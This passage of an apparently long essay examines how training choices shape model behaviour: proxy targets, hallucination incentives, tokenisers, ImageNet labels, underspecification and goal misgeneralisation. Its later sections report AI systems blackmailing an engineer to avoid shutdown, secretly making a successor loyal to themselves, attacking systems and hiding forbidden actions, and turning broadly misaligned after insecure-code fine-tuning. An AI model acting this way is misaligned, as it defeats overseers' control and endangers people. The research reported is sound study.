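The language models behind chatbots fail the second condition badly. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn the distribution of a huge body of text under log loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that matching that distribution exactly would take an impractically large amount of text.

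They also show that a weaker result still holds. Suppose a model assigns too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely. Scaling those probabilities down together, and the others up, would then lower the loss. Any model flexible enough to make this one adjustment should therefore end pretraining with about the right total probability on its likely statements, even if it is wrong about many of them individually. This is a modest form of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. It does not require knowledge, since a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also be calibrated in this sense.

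OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after a later stage of reinforcement learning, when log loss was no longer the objective. The later stage also brought new data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Still, someone who knew only the two objectives would have had reason to expect calibration from the first but not from the second.

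### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model learns to predict a recorded quantity, which may not be what people want to know. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, argues that quantitative analysis requires proxies, measurable stand-ins for the things people care about. The best-known example of a proxy going wrong comes from American health care.

US health systems buy algorithms that identify patients with complex needs so that they can offer those patients extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that affected millions of patients and gave each one a risk score. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

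Obermeyer and colleagues traced the racial disparity to the algorithm's target. The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

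A simplified example with invented figures shows how an accurate model produces this result. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each serious condition a White patient has and $1,500 on each one a Black patient has, and offers help to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. If the predictions are perfect, a White patient qualifies with three conditions and a Black patient needs four, so Black patients with a score of $6,000 are sicker than White patients with the same score. If the team instead trains the model to predict the number of conditions and offers help to anyone with at least three, both groups qualify at the same level of illness.

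The gap in this example does not depend on how the model works. Even the best possible prediction of cost would have the same gap, so a larger network or more billing records would not close it. The algorithm's makers could have tested it on new patients, found that it predicted their costs accurately and rated it highly. Malik describes such problems as a chain, in which the results of a test are only as meaningful as the setup of the model, and the setup is only as meaningful as the measurements behind it.

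The case is strong evidence for premise 2, but the target alone does not explain the disparity. If the health system had spent equal amounts on equally sick patients, a model trained on cost would not have produced this gap. To predict the gap, a critic who read "target: annual cost" in the algorithm's documentation would also have needed to know how spending differed between Black and White patients. To measure it, the researchers needed the scores and separate evidence of the patients' health, but they did not need to know how the algorithm turned records into scores.

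A critic can check a target before a model exists. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends testing the target's predictive validity, meaning whether it predicts other outcomes it should be related to. If the target is health costs, an analyst could compare last year's spending with blood pressure readings or later emergencies, separately for Black and White patients. If patients in one group were sicker at the same level of spending, that would warn the team about using costs as the target.

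### How a team arrives at a target

People have to choose a target to represent their goal. A bank that wants to lend to creditworthy customers has no direct measure of creditworthiness in its records. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* uses this example to describe problem formulation, the work of turning a policy or business goal into something a model can predict. The bank might choose the probability that a customer misses a payment. It also has to decide which facts about customers the model may use and which people the model will make predictions for. A bank that cares about lasting financial hardship could choose repeated missed payments instead, and a model predicting that target would rank some customers differently.

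For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months with a corporate data science team, studying how it formulated problems. They describe this work as uncertain and difficult, involving many people and activities, and report that a particular formulation may prevail even when an alternative seems ethically preferable. They argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on how the team posed the problem as on any property of the model, though critics often take the formulation for granted and look for unfairness in the finished model.

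Fieldwork with one team cannot show how often teams choose poor formulations, but it does show why a critic should be careful about inferring a team's motives from its target. A team may choose patients' costs as the target only because health systems and insurers already record them in dollars, while a measure of illness has to be assembled from diagnoses, test results and visits that some patients never made. The model will then behave just as it would if the team had believed that cost and need were identical.

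Critics can therefore examine both the target and how the team chose it. Knowing the target helps them predict what the model will do, while knowing how it was chosen helps them decide whom to hold responsible and what would have to change for the next team to choose better. Passi and Barocas conclude that anyone who wants to improve such projects has to attend to the practical work of formulating problems.

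### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A loss or reward shapes a model during training, but people also grade models afterwards and often use those grades to guide the next version. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state as fact. For example, when they asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

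Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can know one only from having seen it. They prove that a calibrated model will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear only once, the model can be expected to give false answers for at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. The proof applies to models that have had no further training after pretraining. Developers can avoid hallucination by building a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know", though few people would find it useful.

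Developers then train the model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests for the errors that remain. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the average for a guess falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model does better to abstain.

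More generally, let p be the chance of being right and k the penalty for an error. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)k

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any chance at all makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks print the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adapt to it and testers can see whether it does.

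They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth used a ten-point scale, on which admitting ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. On tests like these, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. If developers keep the versions that score best, they will tend to keep the ones that guess.

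*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another cause of the same behaviour. Many developers ask people to compare a language model's answers. They then train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as the language model's reward. Because people often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, the second model scores confident answers highly, and the language model learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

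The calculation about guessing is correct for anything that maximises its expected score, but benchmark scores affect a model's behaviour less directly than a training loss does. A benchmark usually measures a model without changing its weights. It can affect later models if developers train for that kind of test or use it to choose between versions, which they do to varying degrees. Kalai and colleagues base their argument on these incentives. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model identically except for the penalty on wrong answers, then compare how often each copy guessed.

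### What models under similar grading have in common

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that measures guessing separately from knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer, and the models have to answer without searching the web. The instructions tell them that it is better to admit they do not know than to get the answer wrong. Another model then sorts the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Two of the measures are

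hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model that maximised it would answer only when more than 50 per cent sure. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

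Hallucination rates reported in autumn 2026 differ widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

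A low rate does not necessarily go with a high net score. On the results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and got 68 per cent of all the questions right. Argon also scores 46, but it got only 48 per cent right. For every 100 questions, Fable must therefore give about 22 wrong answers and Argon about 2. Changing the penalty for an error changes which of them looks better:

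| Points lost for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Argon (48 right, 2 wrong) | Claude Fable 5.1 (68 right, 22 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 68 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 44 | 24 |

Right-or-wrong grading uses the top row, where Fable is not penalized for its readiness to answer. A user who is harmed by every error might prefer Argon, even though it leaves about half the questions unanswered.

A shared style of grading may help to explain why so many models gave wrong answers in 2025 despite instructions to admit ignorance. But if leading developers face much the same public benchmarks, those benchmarks alone cannot explain why one model has a rate of 4 per cent and another 59 per cent. The difference must come from something that varies between the models, such as the developers' own training data, rewards or instructions to the people who compare answers.

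Differences between Google's own models support the same conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Google's next large model, Argon, had a rate of 15 per cent on the earlier version of the test, but answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 55 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A developer can evidently make a model much less likely to give wrong answers while most of its competitors' models still give them often.

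One possible reason is that Google responded to the new test. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in the overall index it uses to rank models, so a developer that wants a high rank now has a reason to reduce errors. If so, this would support Kalai and colleagues, since a change in grading would have changed behaviour. But OpenAI's models are in the same index and have rates above 50 per cent, so the incentive has not had the same effect everywhere.

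Some of the variation may also come from how the hallucination rate is measured. A wrong answer counts towards the rate whether the model was guessing or was 95 per cent sure of a falsehood it had learned. The instructions do not say how sure a model should be before it answers, so two models with the same knowledge could apply different thresholds while both follow the instructions. Stating the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would remove that ambiguity.

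A critic who knew only that developers use right-or-wrong benchmarks could reasonably predict that their models would sometimes guess. To predict which models would guess most, the critic would need to test the models or know what each company rewarded in training, which companies mostly keep private.

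## What a model takes from the symbols and texts it is trained on

Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model takes in and produces only tokens. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out that developers choose the tokeniser before they train the model, and that the model cannot revise it. This is close to an ideal case for premise 3, because anyone with a copy of the tokeniser can see exactly how it will cut up any sentence. The training texts are a harder case because they bring in ideas that developers never chose one by one, including ideas about how AI systems behave.

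### How a tokeniser cuts up a word and a number

Most language models use byte pair encoding, a method originally used to compress data. The tokeniser builds its vocabulary from a sample of text, as described in *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024). Suppose the sample consists of "dog" six times, "dogs" three times and "log" twice.

1. The vocabulary starts with the single characters d, o, g, s and l.
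2. The program counts neighbouring pairs. "o" stands before "g" 11 times, more often than any other pair occurs, so the program adds "og" to the vocabulary.
3. It counts again. "d" now stands before "og" 9 times, so it adds "dog".
4. "dog" stands before "s" 3 times, so it adds "dogs".

The program stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers set in advance. If they leave room for only two additions, the model receives "dogs" as two tokens, "dog" and "s". If they leave room for three, it receives the word as a single token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same word to explain why this matters. With two tokens, the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine it with the plural ending, whereas a single token represents both.

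The model gets an arbitrary number for each token, say 4,217 for "dogs", and looks up that token's row of adjustable values. The number does not show that the word begins with d or has four letters, so the model can learn such things only indirectly.

Digits go through the same procedure. In GPT-3's vocabulary, 710 might have its own token while 711 did not, because 710 was more common in the sample. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI instead gave every string of one, two or three digits its own token, and the tokeniser splits longer numbers into threes from the left. It turns 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, whereas people using commas group the digits from the right, as 8,302,080.

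### An experiment with digits

Singh and Strouse tested whether grouping a number's digits from the left or the right affected arithmetic in OpenAI's 2023 models. They could not send tokens to the models directly, so they put commas into the numbers, which forced the tokeniser to group the digits from the right.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
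| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

The groups in the right-hand column line up: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. The groups in the left-hand column do not line up because the sum has one more digit than the numbers being added, so 830 counts ten-thousands while 118 counts hundred-thousands.

Adding commas to change the standard grouping of digits raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on 90 addition problems from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. But commas also make numbers look more like those in ordinary text, and they add tokens, which gives the model extra steps of computation. Singh and Strouse therefore tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hashes instead, and these worked about as well. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus sign.

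When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping. When the sum was longer, accuracy with the standard grouping fell to 8.25 per cent, and in nearly every failure the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Problems that required more carrying were no harder for the model.

A critic who knew the tokeniser could have predicted that sums with an extra digit would cause trouble. This supports the weak reading of the argument, since the prediction requires no access to the weights. But nothing in the tokeniser singles out the fourth digit, and that detail surprised Singh and Strouse too.

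The models could also work around the problem. When Singh and Strouse used worked examples to prompt GPT-3.5 to repeat each sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the sums already had commas. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and weakest in its June 2023 version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presume was smaller.

### Different tokenisers, and none

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and collection of texts but different tokenisers. They then asked the models easy questions in five languages, altering the text in ways that real users do, for instance by typing Turkish on an English keyboard, so that "ş" becomes "s". One of the models least affected by these changes had no learned vocabulary and processed text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. Every model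 was trained on 100 billion tokens, but tokenisers differ in how much text a token covers. The byte model was more robust than the one with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2, although it was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the other on 471.

Developers often give the tokeniser little thought. Meta reused GPT-2's for its OPT models, and *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) finds that teams rarely document why they borrow one. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) says byte pair encoding dominates partly because it is the default in popular training software and partly because earlier open models influenced later ones. A model that borrows a tokeniser also inherits its effects on performance. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of tokenisers, with one setting changed in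 each pair. The largest change came from building the tokeniser on English text alone, which made the models worse at predicting text on average across 31 languages.

Switching to bytes has drawbacks too. *Byte Language Models* (2026) finds that byte models do better than models with ordinary tokens at the same number of parameters, but worse for the same amount of training computation. *Bolmo* (2025) and *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) avoid training from scratch by converting finished models. Zhang and colleagues cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open model, from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued training it. When answering without first reasoning in writing, the converted model scored 84.0 per cent on CUTE, a test of character-level tasks such as spelling, compared with 75.2 per cent before conversion. It lost four to six points on several other tests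 and produced Chinese text about four times more slowly. Some of the gain on CUTE may come from the extra training, which included a dictionary of more than 12,000 Chinese characters.

The original model's score of 75.2 per cent is as interesting as the improvement, because its tokens hid the spelling of words and it still learned a good deal of it, presumably from dictionaries, misspellings and other places where people write words out letter by letter. A much smaller model that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained for *Alignment Pretraining* scored only 33 per cent on CUTE. The two groups ran the test separately, so the exact gap means little, but a critic who knew only that both tokenisers hid letters would have expected both models to spell poorly.

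A model cannot output a symbol that its vocabulary lacks, however much it is trained. For example, the tokeniser of T5, a Google model from 2020, cannot represent curly braces, which many programming languages require. A critic can rely on predictions based on missing symbols, but predictions that a model will find something difficult because of its tokens are much less safe, especially for larger models.

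Bytes are not neutral either. The usual encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters, so the converted Qwen model needs three steps to write one of those characters.

### Categories from a dictionary of English

Category labels are also symbols. The best-known set belongs to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group introduced in 2009 and that became the standard test in computer vision. The group took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller started at Princeton in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into sets and arranges the nouns in a hierarchy, with "beagle" under "hound" and "hound" under "dog".

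The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories. More than a hundred are dog breeds, many of which the organisers added to test fine distinctions. Other oddities came from the WordNet dictionary. "Sunglasses" and "sunglass" are separate categories because WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for lighting fires with the sun. The photographs under "sunglass" mostly show sunglasses, so a network has to learn to separate two sets of pictures that mostly show the same thing.

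The makers of ImageNet searched the web for each category's name and paid workers to check whether the pictures showed it. A worker who agreed that a picture contained a desk did not have to say whether it also contained a computer. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) found that more than a fifth of the images contained objects from several categories, although each image has only one label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 6 per cent of the labels were wrong in the validation set, which researchers use to compare their models.

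In *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's validation images and allowed more than one per image. Recent models had improved much less when scored against the new labels than against the old ones. Part of their apparent progress may therefore have come from reproducing the quirks of the original labels.

The full ImageNet also had 2,832 categories of people. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), including two of ImageNet's creators, reviewed these in *Towards Fairer Datasets* and marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. Some were insults that had been part of English long before image classifiers existed, and the ImageNet team imported them from a dictionary without removing them.

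### Stories about AI in the training text

Some web pages used to train models discuss films about murderous computers, chatbots that lie or how an AI might deceive its makers. Tice and colleagues tested whether such material makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and changed only the material about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

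They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios, but Tice and colleagues kept the situations in a second set out of the documents.

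| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The difference between the top two rows is the best available measure of what a model picks up from ordinary writing about AI. The bottom row shows how much a developer can change a model by deliberately adding text. The extra documents about bad behaviour made little difference, and none on the second set of questions, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of it.

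These models are small, with one training run each, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. A model that picks the sinister option may only be predicting what an AI in such a passage would do. But when a language model is prompted as an AI assistant, it also produces its own behaviour by predicting what an AI would do.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four versions the same further training for helpfulness and safety. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the version trained on stories of well-behaved AIs. But the version trained on extra stories of bad AIs also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a fault more easily if the model has already been trained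 on clear examples of it. Someone who had read only the training documents would probably have predicted the reverse.

### Advice, principles and stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports related experiments on Anthropic's own models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had them act on their own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in its training texts, most likely science fiction. They support this with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

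Kutasov and colleagues therefore had language models write different training texts. Some were documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and others were stories about AIs acting well, many of which involved nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Training on a large mixture of these texts cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This shows that text about AI can change what a model does in situations quite different from those the text describes. It does not establish that science fiction caused the original fault, because Kutasov and colleagues added stories about AIs behaving well without removing stories about AIs behaving badly. Tice and colleagues did remove such text, but from the training data of much smaller models.

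Another set of experiments began with a model that misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of cases across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and more such examples brought it to about 1 per cent. Both sets would look alike in a summary of the training data, as thousands of cases of an AI declining to cheat. A critic would have to read the examples, and know what to look for, to see why one set worked much better.

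The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, with no temptations for the AI itself. These conversations matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on cases like the tests had mostly improved test scores.

Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Lindsey (2026) wrote seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This conflicts less than it seems to with the account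 by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious training carried over badly and whose successes came from a few tests on older models. Training can also generalise too broadly, since a small range of unsafe examples can make a model misbehave in many other contexts.

The constitution gives anyone judging Claude by its frame an unusually full statement of what its makers want. Lindsey's experience suggests that the document is a better guide to their intentions than to how Claude will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

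### Whose assumptions these are

Researchers choose a tokeniser's method, sample and vocabulary size, or they choose another team's tokeniser, and they could have chosen differently. ImageNet's categories were only partly the researchers' choice, because its makers chose the dictionary but not what English has words for. Researchers had even less say in what stories contain, since no one at an AI company decided that computers in films should so often turn on their crews.

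Researchers choose the texts a model is trained on, but usually not for how those texts portray AI. Tice and colleagues used a public collection of web pages whose makers had tuned it to raise scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its picture of AI was a side effect. Before experiments like these, it would have been odd to call that picture the researchers' assumption, since they had neither written it nor thought about it. Developers now know they can alter it with 1 per cent of extra text, so leaving it alone is a decision, and a critic can fairly hold them responsible for it.

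That makes developers responsible for the stories, but it doesn't mean the stories express the developers' beliefs. Knowing only that a model learned from human writing doesn't help a critic much, because human writing includes both loyal and treacherous robots. Tice and colleagues had to train and test their models to find out that training on ordinary text led to the misaligned choice 45 per cent of the time.

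People can examine a tokeniser in an afternoon, as premise 3 requires. Reading 500 billion tokens of text at 250 words a minute would take a person nearly 3,000 years, so researchers search it with software, which finds what they tell it to look for. The list that Tice and colleagues used flagged about 9 per cent of their main training data, including passages about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list was not designed to catch a novel about a butler who deceives his employer, though a model might also learn something about assistants from such a book.

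## Why the same training setup can yield different models

Two models trained on the same texts, with the same tokeniser and loss, can still behave differently on cases that the training data did not cover. This is the main objection to the strong reading of the argument, which holds that the frame determines what a model does. Researchers have tested this by training many models within the same frame and comparing the results.

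### Models that fit equally well

The two rules for the spam filter are a small example. Rule A and rule B both fit the three labelled emails and disagree only about the fourth. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define this condition for a whole training setup. Let F be the family of functions that the architecture allows and P the training distribution. The risk of a model f is its average loss on cases from P,

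R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input, Y the correct output and ℓ the loss. If m is the lowest risk that the setup can reach and ε is a small tolerance, the models that do about equally well form the set

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ m + ε }

A training setup is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This is harmless as long as they all behave the same way wherever people use them. It becomes a problem when two members disagree on cases from some other distribution, because the team cannot tell which one it has by using a test set drawn from P.

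Suppose two filters each misjudge at most 5 per cent of emails from P. At least one is wrong whenever they disagree, so they disagree on at most 10 per cent of those emails. But the disagreements may all fall on one kind of message. If 3 per cent of the emails mention money and come from strangers, one filter could block all of them and the other could let them all through. If P contains no such emails, the 10 per cent limit doesn't restrict how the filters treat them.

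Opacity does not cause this. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with the SIR model of an epidemic, whose three equations anyone can read. At the start of an outbreak almost everybody is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the equation for infections becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I

Early case counts therefore reveal the difference between the infection rate β and the removal rate γ, but not either rate alone. The largest share of people infected at one time depends on their ratio r = β/γ, and equals 1 − (1 + ln r)/r. Two invented diseases show how far apart the forecasts can be:

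| | β per day | γ per day | Early growth, β − γ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stay infectious for 10 days | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30% |
| People stay infectious for 2 days | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.5% |

Both rows fit the first weeks of data equally well. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on where gradient descent happened to start, and some predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists rule out wrong answers by adding outside evidence to the frame, such as measurements of how long patients remain infectious.

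### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration in a neural network is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second. Every run used the same examples and the same copy of BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small final layer, which picks the answer.

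All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary pairs of test sentences, and any two models gave the same answer on an average of 93 per cent of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it.

| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% |
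| Extra phrase after the subject | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% |
| Passive turned into active | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% |

Part of this was predictable from the training data. The researchers who built the diagnostic pairs expected models trained on such data to treat shared words as a sign of implication, and on the passive sentences every run made that mistake. But on the swapped sentences, models from the same training setup ranged from complete failure to being right two times in three. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by other researchers that the models that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the training loss, so small downhill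 steps would not lead from one group to the other.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in other fields, often changing only the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They trained 50 image classifiers that scored an average of 75.9 per cent on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, but only to 0.3 points on artificially brightened copies. The training setup therefore constrained behaviour fairly well when the pictures were brightened but poorly when they were pixelated, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the standard test scores.

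In their medical example, the difference could more easily hurt someone. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs from four types of camera, changing only the random seed used to start fine-tuning. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a fifth type of camera than on the standard test. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types but visibly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic using that fifth type could therefore get trustworthy or misleading risk estimates, depending on which seed its model happened to use.

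D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from faults that every good model will have because of the frame. For example, doctors sometimes circle patches of skin in ink when they suspect cancer. If the training photographs include the ink, a model can lower its error by using it, so every model with the lowest possible error will use it. The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had the same kind of fault. A critic can foresee such a fault without examining any particular model, because retraining with a new seed would not remove it.

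### The agent that ran past the coin

Training can also produce the same unintended solution every time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent could get the full reward either by seeking the coin or by running to the right.

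Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions an agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it were maximising something other than its training reward. Unlike the cost target in health care, the reward here was exactly what the designers wanted.

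The result was consistent across seeds, so the frame determined it more than it had for BERT. Both goals fitted the training levels, but the learning method evidently favoured one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learners tend to adopt stand-ins for the intended goal that are simpler or give more frequent feedback. To find out which stand-in the agent had learned, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, so "go right" described its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Yet a second network, trained alongside it on the same levels to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different things.

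Small changes to the training levels made a large difference. When the coin lay in a random place in 2 per cent of them, agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the reward over quite a large region before agents stopped relying on its usual position. The learning method matters as well. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with a different method generalised to the coin, though it had also kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards.

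Anyone who inspected the training levels could have noticed that the coin was always at the end and asked what would happen if it moved, but predicting the answer is harder. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, but nothing in the task description implies that colour should matter more than shape.

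### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a more surprising case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning or comment. Someone who read this task definition would expect the model to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before.

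The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests. But its behaviour also changed in conversations unrelated to programming, where its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, another model classified 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers chose questions that leave room for alarming answers, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

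Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

1. Models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it.
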